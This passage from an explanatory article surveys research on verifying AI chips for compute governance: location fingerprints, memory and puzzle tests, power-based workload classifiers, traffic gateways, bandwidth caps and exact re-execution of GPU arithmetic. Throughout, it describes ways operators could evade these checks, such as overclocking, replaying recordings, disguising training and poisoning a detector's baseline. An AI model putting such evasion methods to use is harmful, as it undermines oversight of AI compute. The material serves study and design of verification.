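If the fingerprint were fixed, someone could record it, move the chip and send the recording. The program therefore takes a random number, called a seed, that determines which thread in each unit races and how long it waits first. The same chip produces a different fingerprint for each seed. Before sale, the maker would run the program with many seeds and store the results. After the sale, a landmark would send one of those seeds that it had not used before and compare the chip's answer with the stored one.

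Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, running each of two seeds ten times on every chip. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, accuracy was 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

This is a good result for a first attempt, and all the chips were the same model. But a real register might hold millions of chips. The verifier would at least know which chip was supposed to answer, so it could compare the reply with that chip's record alone. That requires a cut-off for how close a match has to be, and Tee and Happel tested only whether the closest match was the right one. They also saw occasional large differences between runs on the same chip, so a strict cut-off might reject honest owners. They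 haven't yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as chips age, heat up or travel.

To check a chip once a day for five years, a verifier would need a stored record covering about 1,800 seeds, with eight runs per seed. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so making the record would occupy the chip for nearly 12 hours before sale. A record for weekly checks would take less than two hours.

The running time causes a more serious problem for location. At 2.9 seconds, the program takes about a thousand times as long as the signal's 3 ms trip in the Singapore example. If the owner moved the chip to Shenzhen and made the program run just 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the chip, this would save 29 ms. That is more than the 26 ms the signal needs to travel to Shenzhen and back, so the timing check wouldn't detect the move. Ordinary variation in the running time could also hide it. Tee and Happel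 recognise both dangers but don't report how much the running time varied in their tests. They also say that the scheme is secure only if nobody can simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint without having it, and testing this would take repeated attempts to break the system.

### Mapping the delays inside a GPU

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), Faruk Alpay and Taylan Alpay took a different approach, designed for customers who rent a GPU and want to check that they got what they paid for. They measured how long each compute unit took to read from different regions of memory and put the results in a table, or latency map, with a row for each unit and a column for each region. A customer can make this map without special access to the machine or help from Nvidia.

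The map was very steady. Alpay and Alpay remeasured it about once a minute for six hours on an RTX 5090, a gaming GPU, running at full load. The median jitter, or variation over time, was 0.09 clock cycles, about 0.025% of the time an average memory access takes.

The map of signal delays also showed the chip's large-scale layout. Nvidia's B200 consists of two dies joined together, each with half of the 148 compute units. Reading memory on the same die took 278 cycles, while reading from the other die took 308. The H200 showed a similar division in its cache, and the older V100 showed none. A cloud company that charged for a B200 but supplied a V100 would therefore have trouble faking the B200's map.

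Alpay and Alpay also report that they could tell two dies apart. They took readings for each of the 358 compute units on an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, removed differences in overall speed, and assigned every unit to the correct chip. But the two products have different numbers of compute units and different amounts of cache, so the result doesn't show that the method could distinguish two RTX 5090s, which a verifier looking for a decoy would need. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for the claim that chips of the same model can be distinguished. Tee and Happel's test on 24 identical models is better evidence for that claim, though it used a different kind of fingerprint.

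To check servers' locations, Alpay and Alpay used public landmarks, mostly from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices hosted by volunteers. They checked whether each server could be at its claimed site and whether the timings ruled out 11 decoy sites.

| Server | Landmarks that responded | Radius of the smallest circle | Decoy sites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First server, in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |
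| V100 | 167 | 298 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200 | 169 | 79 km | 11 of 11 |

The B200's nearest landmark got a reply in 0.79 ms, and the combined measurements placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre. Alpay and Alpay had to discard one of the 169 landmarks because its timing was physically impossible, probably as a result of an incorrect registered location. The first server, in Bulgaria, had no landmark close by, and its circle of possible locations was so large that it included Reykjavik. Most of the decoys in that test were easy to reject, such as Sydney and Tokyo, so the test provides little evidence that the method would work near a border where the forbidden country is 100 km away.

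These location results would be harder to trust if the owner were a smuggler. The landmarks timed replies from the server's network connection, while the GPU made its latency map separately. A machine in the approved building could therefore answer the network test while the GPU made its map somewhere else, even though Alpay and Alpay put both results into one certificate and argue that the fingerprint prevents such a substitution. The map also stays the same by design, so an owner who controlled the software could record it once and submit it again. Tee and Happel use random seeds to try to prevent this reuse, and they require the timed reply to contain the fingerprint.

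### Chips that never answer

All these methods work only if the chip is switched on, connected, and running the right software. They can't track a chip in a crate, and IAPS's comparison of near-term methods notes that officials can see little during shipping and warehousing. An owner can also keep the chip offline or refuse to install the firmware update. A smuggled cluster can train a model without connecting to a landmark, though it needs fast links between its own chips.

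Like a missing attestation, a chip's failure to respond doesn't prove smuggling, since some honest owners keep their computers off the internet for security. IAPS suggests a central register of chips and their declared locations, so that investigators can start with the chips that have stopped responding. If forty chips from the same reseller stopped responding in the same week, for instance, investigators would have reason to visit.

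A stronger option is region locking, in which a chip slows down or stops if it can't verify its location. Printer makers already do something similar with ink cartridges. A smuggler who kept a chip from responding to location checks would lose computing power, but the chip would need a trustworthy clock to determine when its last successful check had expired. Honest owners would also lose computing time during a long network failure.

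Even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chip. A company in Shenzhen could rent a GPU in Singapore over the internet, and the landmark would still receive the chip's reply in 3 ms. Like an attestation report, the check would not show what the chip was being used for.

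## What memory, timing and power reveal about a chip's work

A busy chip takes longer to do any extra job an inspector gives it, and a chip with full memory has no room for an inspector's data. In February 2026, Monfared and colleagues used these effects to test whether an outsider could tell how heavily someone was using a GPU without trusting the GPU or its host computer. Their method needs no signing key or tamper-proof counter. Other researchers have measured the electric current a GPU draws, which the operator's software can't misreport because the inspector owns the sensor.

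### Puzzles that take longer on a busy chip

In three of the four tests by Monfared and colleagues, the inspector sends a puzzle over the network, then checks the GPU's answer and how long it took.

In the hash puzzle, the GPU has to find an input whose hash is below a set limit, which it can only do by guessing. If each guess succeeds with probability *p* and the GPU makes *R* guesses a second, the average time to a solution is 1/(*Rp*) seconds. For example, with odds of one in 16 million and 8 million guesses a second, a solution takes two seconds on average. A GPU that is also running a language model makes fewer guesses a second, so its average time is longer. Solution times vary widely by chance, and Monfared and colleagues suggest using at least 20 solutions. With 20, the average still has a random error of about 22%.

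The second puzzle is a delay function. The GPU squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a very large number, and repeats this about a million times. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't run the steps in parallel. The GPU also returns a short proof that the inspector can check without repeating all the steps. The time to solve this puzzle varies much less than the time to solve the hash puzzle.

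The third puzzle is to multiply two large matrices, *A* and *B*, on the tensor cores, which do over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. To check the product *C*, the inspector picks a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. A wrong product passes one round at most half the time, so it passes five rounds at most about 3% of the time. For the experiment's 32,768-row matrices, five rounds take roughly one two-thousandth as much arithmetic as the multiplication.

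The fourth test checks whether the GPU still holds data that the inspector stored in its memory.

| Test | Part of the GPU it depends on | Tested on | Time to notice a change | Extra power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | General-purpose units and memory | T4 | Long, because it needs many samples | Continuous |
| Delay function | General-purpose units | T4 | Medium | Continuous |
| Matrix puzzle | Tensor cores | H100 | Long, because it needs many samples | High |
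| Memory test | HBM | H100 | Very short | Negligible |

Monfared and colleagues ran language models alongside each test. On the T4, a small and fairly old Nvidia chip, a model that used about 9 GB of memory delayed the hash puzzle more than one that used 2 GB. The delay function was sensitive to programs that used the general-purpose units, while the matrix puzzle was sensitive to programs that used the tensor cores. An inspector who sent both of these tests could get some idea of which part of the chip was busy.

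Nobody was trying to cheat in these experiments, though. An operator who controls the GPU could pause a hidden job when a puzzle arrives and resume it afterwards. Constant puzzles would prevent this but would take computing power from honest work. Monfared and colleagues measured a noticeable slowdown in ten-minute runs. They set no cut-off between innocent and suspicious delays and give no rates for false alarms or missed cases. They describe the results as statistical indications of use and don't claim to prove what a chip was doing.

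### Filling the memory with an inspector's data

The memory test is harder to evade because an operator can pause a program instantly but needs time to move a large model. The inspector sends the GPU a big block of random data to keep in its HBM. Then, at unpredictable moments up to two minutes apart in the experiment, the inspector sends a fresh random number. The GPU must combine this number with the stored data, compute a hash and return it. The random data can't be compressed, and the GPU can't fetch pieces of it in advance because each step of the hash determines which piece the next step needs.

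Suppose the block is 20 GB and the GPU is an H100, which reads its HBM at up to 3.35 TB/s. Reading the whole block takes about 6 ms. If the operator has moved the block to the host's memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a link of about 64 GB/s, which takes about 310 ms. The inspector can therefore tell from the delay whether the data was on the chip.

Monfared and colleagues made 550 measurements with a 60 GB block. Answers took over 350 ms longer when the block was in the host's memory. Reading all 60 GB over a 64 GB/s link would take more than 900 ms, so each test may have used only part of the block. The difference was still clear when the inspector was on a remote machine.

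The delay would be shorter on newer hardware. At Nvidia's peak rates for Rubin, the GPU would read 20 GB in 0.9 ms from HBM and 22 ms from the host, a difference that a slow network connection could hide. Reading a 200 GB block would take 9 ms from HBM and 222 ms from the host.

The block also limits what else the chip can do. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM, so a 60 GB block leaves 20 GB. That is enough for the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, which take up 14 GB at 16 bits each. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model don't fit, since they take up 140 GB at 16 bits each and 35 GB even when compressed to 4 bits. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the H100, the model pushed part of the block into the host's memory and the answers slowed visibly.

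An operator could instead leave the block untouched and keep the hidden model in the host's memory. The GPU would then have to fetch 140 GB over the slow link for each full pass through the model, which takes over two seconds. A chatbot normally makes one such pass for every word or part of a word. The operator could answer many requests in each pass, which would keep the model usable but much less efficient.

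Honest users would lose memory too. Monfared and colleagues found that the test hardly slowed a model running alongside it, but three-quarters of an H100's memory is a lot to give up. The test would suit chips that are supposed to be idle, such as those a country had agreed to switch off. On a working chip, the inspector could fill only the space that the declared model leaves free. Operators normally use this space for the KV cache of each conversation, so the chip could serve fewer people at a time.

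The test also can't identify the individual chip. Monfared and colleagues add a check based on tiny rounding differences between GPU models, but every H100 rounds the same way. Another H100 could therefore hold the data and respond in the first one's place. This would help an operator with undeclared chips, but not one who has declared every chip, because the second H100 would also need to hold its own block.

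### Snapshots of a model's weights

The memory test can make it hard to run a large undeclared model, but it doesn't show what the operator is doing with a declared one. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed recording the weights. As Ansari describes the scheme, firmware on the chip would save a snapshot of the weights from time to time, compute a hash of it, and store the hash or send it to a server the inspector trusts. Inspectors would later pick some chips at random and check whether the declared training led from one snapshot to the next.

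The hash commits the developer to the weights without revealing them. Random selection keeps the number of inspections low. If a tenth of the chips had taken part in undeclared training, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96% of the time. But developers split large models across many chips, so each hash covers only one chip's share of the weights, and the inspector has to know how the shares fit together.

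Shavit built on proof-of-learning, an earlier method for showing that someone had trained a model in a particular way, and acknowledged that the protocols for checking snapshots still needed work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discussed a version in which a separate secure processor beside the AI chip saves snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the declared work. They thought engineers could design and test such a device in under two years and add it to existing chips.

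This hasn't happened yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes logs made by the chip's own security features among six possible layers of verification, but it lists unsolved technical problems and says that operators might have to replace insecure chips. Ansari's 2026 review still puts proof of training among the mechanisms that lack a working prototype. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) says that this kind of scheme needs monitoring firmware that outsiders can confirm is genuine, and that no such firmware exists.

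### Why HBM is hard to tap

A recorder between the processor and HBM could in principle give a much fuller account of a chip's work than occasional snapshots. Kimpson and colleagues cite research from 2020 that recovered the structure of AI models from memory traffic. Attackers have also recorded the traffic of ordinary server memory. In TEE.fail, a 2025 attack that Monfared and colleagues cite, researchers did this by putting a device between a processor and its DDR5 memory. DDR5 modules plug into sockets, which gives an attacker or an inspector an obvious place to insert such a device.

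HBM has no socket, because the stacks are inside the processor's package. The eight stacks on a Rubin GPU have more than 16,000 data connections in all, and each carries about 11 billion bits a second at the GPU's peak rate. To tap a finished chip, someone would have to open the package and connect to a large share of these tiny wires without disturbing the signals. The tap would also collect up to 22 TB of data a second, far too much to store, so it would have to reduce the data to counts or fingerprints as it arrives.

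A chip designer could avoid the need to open the package by building in the monitor from the start, either in the base die under each memory stack or in a chiplet (a small extra die beside the others). However, only new chips would have the monitor, and inspectors would have to trust the companies that made and assembled the parts.

Other proposals put the monitor outside the package, where it is easier to add and inspect. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie and colleagues in which a guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It could examine data that enters or leaves the package, but it would probably miss the traffic between the AI chip's processor and HBM. Baker and colleagues suggest taps on the links between chips, and note that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

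### Classifying work from a chip's own readings

An inspector may be able to learn enough about a chip's work without seeing the data it processes. A GPU reports its power use, temperature and memory use, and classifiers can use these readings to recognise training. The 95% accuracy that Ansari reports for them, based on data from the MIT Supercloud cluster, may not measure how well they do this. Ansari takes the figure from *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, who credit it to a 2022 study and describe the task as "distinguishing AI workloads across ten different model architectures". That could mean telling one kind of AI model from another.

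The data are also old and come from users with little reason to hide anything. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang and Chen (2022) invited researchers to identify jobs from the cluster's logs so that operators could run the cluster more efficiently. According to *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022), the cluster used Nvidia's V100, which is several generations old. Heim and colleagues warn that such results may not apply to the largest AI systems.

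When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, no one had systematically tested detection against users who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They recorded nine standard readings once a second on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, for about 117 GPU-hours. Their classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of the samples as training or something else, but wrongly flagged about 3% of the samples without training. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs doing only permitted work, that rate would produce about 300 false flags in any half-minute, so an inspector would have to look for flags that persist.

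Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to fool the classifier and retraining it on the tricks that worked. They disguised AI training by slowing it down, mixing it with ordinary inference, and making it look like cryptocurrency mining. In the last round, they used a copy of the classifier to help evade it. One program trained only while the copy put the probability of training below 30%, and switched to other work whenever the probability rose. That round's tricks evaded detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier caught every trick included in the retraining, but only 43% to 87% of the training disguised by a new method.

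Training involves more work than inference. After a model processes a piece of text, training needs a second stage, with about twice as much arithmetic as the first, to calculate how to adjust the weights. A developer can disguise this work by spreading it out or hiding it among other jobs, but then training takes longer. Rahman and Tajdari found training across several GPUs easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, partly because the GPUs have to exchange data in recognisable patterns. This is encouraging for inspectors, since the largest models need many GPUs, but the tests used at most eight at a time.

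Reading more detailed performance counters provides more information but greatly slows the work being measured. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE, which distinguishes types of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy by reading 24 counters through Nvidia's profiling tool. The tool adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job takes between 13 and 54 hours. An inspector could use it for a short test but not for continuous monitoring.

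All these results assume that no one has tampered with the readings. A cloud company can trust its GPUs' readings when the customer it monitors controls only their own programs. But an operator who owns the machine could forge the readings or replay old ones, and a better classifier wouldn't help. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for chips that protect the readings from tampering and sign them before they leave the machine.

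### Measuring the current from outside

An inspector can avoid relying on the operator's software by attaching a sensor to the GPU's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle GPU. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it hadn't seen.

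Training is easiest to recognise when the GPU updates the weights. The speed of this step depends mainly on how fast the memory can deliver data, so much of the processor sits idle and the current drops briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of hiding the drop, which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. They tested each method against a classifier that had seen the other three. For three of the methods, the classifier caught at least 99% of the training. The fourth, diluted LoRA, trains only a small set of added weights and surrounds each update with ordinary inference. The classifier caught it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looked for the short drop.

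A sensor like this should also work when Nvidia's confidential computing mode has switched off the performance counters, because the mode barely changes how much power a GPU uses. But someone has to install and protect a sensor for every GPU, and the regulator would probably need people on site all the time.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that classifying work by power use would be difficult against a determined government, but more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method of this kind. The inspector records the current while the operator runs the declared work, then later looks for anything that differs from that recording. The inspector doesn't need examples of forbidden work, so an operator who disguises it in a new way doesn't automatically gain an advantage.

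On an H200 that was supposed to be idle or running a language model, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained training, including training hidden in five different ways. On a separate day, Kimpson mixed 192 short bursts of training into permitted work. The recording cut four short, and the monitor detected all the other 188, typically within three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 GPUs would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. Kimpson used one small model on one GPU, and the simulated cheater didn't adapt to the detector.

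An operator can defeat the method by running some training during the first recording, which is used to set the alarm level. Kimpson set the level with 340 five-second samples of permitted work. Adding 18 samples of training, a minute and a half in total, stopped the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training at all. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still flagged nearly all undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an obvious example would think it was working. Inspectors would need to be sure what the GPU was doing during the recording.

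### How much computing a power meter can rule out

Laws such as the EU's set limits on the number of operations, so an inspector may also want to know how much computing was done. The simplest tool is a meter for the whole building. Ansari reports that the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day in training, a steady 150 kW. But a climate simulation could use as much power, so the reading doesn't show what kind of work was done.

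Even if the inspector knows that the chips are doing AI work, their energy use is a poor measure of how much they are doing. Kimpson and colleagues describe a GPU's power as *P* = *rF* + *P*₀, where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P*₀ is the power for everything else. The meter measures only *P*. The operator can lower *r* by choosing shorter number formats, lower voltages, or numbers that cause fewer transistors to switch, and so perform more operations with the same energy.

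Suppose honest work might use anywhere from 1 to 1.4 joules per trillion operations. If an operator declares 100 trillion operations, the inspector has to accept a reading of up to 140 joules. The operator can do the declared work with 100 joules, which leaves 40 for hidden work. If hidden operations use 0.8 joules per trillion, the operator can do another 50 trillion without raising suspicion.

Hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Nvidia's A100 does up to 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers. If the declared 16-bit work takes half the day, the operator could use the other half for hidden 8-bit work and do as many operations as the chip could do in a full day at 16 bits.

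Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on A100s to calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. In the worst case, the hidden work was 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. This is an upper limit, and a real operator might not be able to achieve every favourable condition at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that used the same energy as honest work and hid work equal to at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

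The limit fell sharply, to 0.059, when the inspector had much more information and control, including the ability to re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions. But 5.9% of a big data centre is still a lot of computing. If the same fraction applied to 10,000 Rubin GPUs at their peak training rate, the meter couldn't rule out 10²⁵ hidden operations, the EU's threshold, after less than six days. With the worst-case figure, this would take about seven hours.

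## Recording a data centre's traffic and re-running its work

An operator could hide work even if an inspector metered the data centre's power. The inspector would have much better evidence of what the chips had done if they could repeat a job and get the same answer. This would require a record of the job's inputs and outputs that the operator couldn't change afterwards.

One place to make this record is the cable between the data centre and the outside world. Harack and colleagues proposed "digital perimeters", which would commit an operator to all the traffic crossing the edge of a cluster. Baker and colleagues considered network taps, which copy the traffic on a link. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues built on these ideas in a design they call a Secure Gateway Device. They have run a simulation in Python but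 haven't built the device. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

### From packets to hashes

Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway for data centres that answer chatbot requests. Data travels in packets, each with a header for addresses and bookkeeping and a payload for the content. The gateway covers every link to the outside, at a point where the traffic no longer has its internet encryption. Outgoing packets go through these steps:

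1. The gateway overwrites every header field that the operator could otherwise set freely.
2. It holds the packets briefly and sends them on at fixed times, so that the gaps between them can't carry a message.
3. A hash processor takes the payloads of a group of packets and computes one hash from them.
4. The processor sends the hash, and nothing else, to the inspector over a separate fibre. The inspector and the operator each note when it arrives.
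5. The operator stores the payloads for as long as the agreement requires.

The gateway also hashes incoming packets. It has to overwrite headers because they can carry hidden messages. If a sender can choose between port numbers 5000 and 5001, for example, each connection can carry one secret bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 MB a day.

The new header values must be unpredictable, or attackers could hijack connections. But if either side picked the values alone, it could use them to send messages. Each side's machine therefore commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the gateway uses a combination of the two.

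Hashing packets in larger groups protects privacy better. Chatbot services often send each token (a word or part of a word) in its own packet, and a model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token and the rest of the packet was predictable, an inspector could hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Hashing 100 packets together would make this guessing infeasible.

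Cankaya and colleagues assume a data centre with 100,000 H100-generation GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, with about 200 bytes of packaging per token. It would send out 40 GB a second, so the operator would have to store 1,260 million GB a year. Hard drives for a year's records would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. That price covers only the drives themselves, but a more compact format could reduce the volume many times over.

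### Avoiding a processor that both sides must trust

The inspector's hash processor handles the operator's unencrypted traffic, so the operator needs to know that the processor isn't leaking secrets. But the inspector can't rely on hashes from the operator's own processor. Using a third company's chip might not solve the problem, because a government could suspect that a rival government had tampered with it.

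Cankaya and colleagues solve this with passive optical splitters, which are pieces of glass that divide the light from one fibre between two others. They have no circuits or software, and both sides can inspect them. A splitter on the fibre to the inspector gives the operator a copy of everything the hash processor sends. The operator has the original packets, so it can compute the same hashes and check that the processor has sent nothing else.

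The inspector's processor could still hide a message in the timing or brightness of its light pulses. To prevent this, the hashes pass through a device belonging to the operator, which retransmits them at its own pace. Because that device could alter the hashes, a second splitter sends a copy of the device's output back to the inspector's processor for comparison. Each side has to trust only its own chips and the glass components.

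Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives a historical reason for this approach. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Guards and inspections would still be necessary, because the gateway can't record data that leaves by another route. An operator might add a hidden cable or send data by radio or through the power lines.

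### Choosing which records to re-run

To audit the operator, the inspector picks some stored hashes at random. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and the data centre sends an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the inspector picks that hash, the operator has to give a closed facility both prompts and the parts of the answers that the hash covers. Computers there run the declared model on the prompts, rebuild the 150 packets and hash them. A match is strong evidence that the operator ran the declared work.

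This facility would hold the developer's weights and its users' conversations. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart called a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". Cankaya suggests putting the facility on the operator's site and giving each side its own computers there. Both sets of computers would re-run the same records, and a result would leave the building only if both sets produced it.

If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

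*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 0.1% of records are false, an inspector who checks 3,200 at random has a 1 − 0.999^3200, or about 96%, chance of finding at least one false record. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a data centre ten times as large needs no more checks if the same share of its records is false. If only 0.001% of records were false, 3,200 checks would find one about 3% of the time, and the inspector would need 320,000 checks to get back to 96%.

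The formula assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check exposed a false record only half the time, 3,200 checks would have about an 80% chance of catching the 0.1% cheat.

This method also covers only work that leaves a record. An operator could train a secret model inside the data centre and send nothing out. The gateway would make it hard to remove the finished weights, and if the operator used the secret model to answer customers, re-running their requests on the declared model should produce different answers. An inspector would need other evidence to find the training itself. Scher and Thiergart discuss "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

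Neither method covers chips the inspector doesn't know about, and attestation doesn't either. A reader raised this objection in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online discussion of Cankaya's working paper. Cankaya agreed and said the solutions were probably more political than technical.

### Why the taps go at the edge

Taps between the chips would show much more of the computation, but they would have to handle far more data. Cankaya and colleagues expect 40 GB a second to leave their whole cluster of 100,000 older GPUs. A single Rubin GPU can send 45 times as much, 1.8 TB a second, to the other GPUs in its rack.

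How easily a link can be tapped also depends on its type. Nvidia owns the NVLink design, so anyone building a tap for it would probably need the company's help. NVLink also runs over copper inside the rack, so an optical splitter won't work on it there. Between servers or racks, each GPU sends on the order of 100 GB a second (up to 200 GB on Rubin), often over Ethernet, an open standard that many companies support. Firms already sell Ethernet taps for links of up to 50 GB a second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of similar devices to record the exact times of trades.

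Baker and colleagues judge that it would be very difficult to tap NVLink, or HBM inside the package. Taps further out are more practical but give an inspector less information. Cankaya adds that delays on the links between chips would slow the computation, and that the numbers on those links mean little unless the inspector knows which tokens they belong to. The outer links carry the prompts and answers themselves.

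### Capping the bandwidth of a group of chips

A slow link could also restrict what chips can do. Scher and Thiergart developed an idea that Gabriel Kulp and colleagues had discussed in 2024. An operator would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would carry enough text for the group to serve a model, but not enough data for the group to join a large training run.

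When several groups of chips train a model together, they ordinarily combine their gradients (the calculated corrections to the weights) after every step. A model with 70 billion weights has 140 GB of gradients at 16 bits each. A group of 128 chips generating text sends out far less data, about 1 MB a second if each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second at about four bytes per token.

Suppose the cap is 10 MB a second. Sending one set of gradients would take nearly four hours, compared with 0.7 seconds over a single Rubin GPU's network connection. Over a run of 100,000 steps, communication alone would take 44 years.

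The cap would inconvenience some honest operators. With 200 bytes of packaging per token, the text from one group would need about 51 MB a second, so the operator would have to use a more compact format. Loading a new 140 GB model would take four hours, and a video-generation service might not work at all.

But the inspector wouldn't need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think operators could add the cap with minor changes to existing equipment, as long as inspectors could visit and monitor the site. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes a related proposal to excuse small clusters with little outside bandwidth from closer checks. In the US, the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets of chips and bandwidth bottlenecks among possible ways to enforce export rules. Nvidia has already sold chips with slower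 interconnects, the A800 and H800, to comply with such rules, though these interconnects were still far faster than the cap would allow.

The main weakness is that groups of chips don't have to exchange data after every training step. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group trains alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes to the model's weights. Later versions compressed the changes to 4 bits per weight, which reduces each exchange for the 70-billion-parameter model from 140 GB to 35 GB.

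Sending 35 GB at 10 MB a second takes 58 minutes in each direction. If the group has 128 H100s, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, and processes a million tokens per step, 500 steps take about 68 minutes, so the link is just fast enough. Longer gaps between exchanges and heavier compression may make the model worse, but a cap of 10 MB a second wouldn't prevent the training. A cap of 1 MB a second would slow it greatly, since each exchange would take almost ten hours, but it would also leave almost no spare capacity for honest work.

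Scher and Thiergart recognise this problem, and warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together.

Faster chips also weaken the cap. At the rate assumed above, 128 H100s would need about six years to reach the EU's threshold. One Rubin rack running at its peak rate could reach it in 46 days without any outside link. The permitted group size would have to shrink as chips improved, but operators may need large groups to serve the largest models.

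A capped group could also help with training by doing only inference. It could produce the answers that a model elsewhere needs for reinforcement learning, and send them out as ordinary text.

### Why a second run can give different numbers

Checking a job by re-running it is complicated because two runs can produce different results even when both are done honestly. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so it rounds as it adds, and the result can depend on the order of the additions.

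In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the result of 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 depends on the order of the operations. At this size, the numbers that the format can represent are 8 apart, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, the answer is 1.

Each number in a matrix product is a sum of many smaller products, often thousands. The order of addition depends on the chip and on the software that divides up the sum. It can also depend on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. Because the order affects rounding, one customer's request can therefore change the last digits in another customer's calculation.

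When two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding error can decide which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers gave a 235-billion-parameter model the same input 1,000 times, had it always choose the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

Changing a single token completely changes the gateway's hash. An inspector can avoid this problem by checking the stored text against the hash, then separately checking whether the declared model could have produced that text. The hash must match exactly, but the model check can either reproduce the original arithmetic exactly or allow for rounding differences.

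### Copying a GPU's arithmetic exactly

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a GPU's arithmetic exactly on an ordinary processor. In one of their examples, a short sum came out as 0 on an Nvidia L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. Their later tests found that the tensor cores in both chips' generations add numbers in the same pattern, so the difference may come from software.

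Nvidia doesn't fully document how its tensor cores add, so Badash and colleagues worked it out by testing them. They put large numbers that cancel out in some input positions and tiny numbers in the others. If the chip adds a tiny number to a large one before the large ones cancel, the tiny number disappears, like the 1 in the example above. By trying every combination of positions, they found which products the chip adds together first.

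Chips of the A100's generation add the first eight products to the running total, then the next eight. Chips of the H100's generation add all sixteen at once and keep one more binary digit. Both generations cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

Badash and colleagues wrote simulators that follow these rules. In tests on 100,000 random pairs of small matrices, the simulators' results matched the GPUs' in every bit. An inspector could use them without owning the same GPU, and the operator wouldn't have to change anything or slow its chips down.

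However, the simulators are slow. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns took between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, a laptop processor. A 70-billion-parameter model does about that much arithmetic per token, so a 500-token answer would take six or seven hours. Re-running 3,200 such answers would take one of these computers more than two years. Badash and colleagues argue that an auditor can accept a slow check because it only has to run once, and they expect a GPU version to be faster.

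The simulators have not yet been connected to a complete model. A language model also uses attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, and implementing it is left to future work. An inspector would also need to know the order in which the operator's software combined the small multiplications. In training, every step builds on the last, so even a tiny mismatch could grow over thousands of steps and produce different weights.

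### Allowing for rounding

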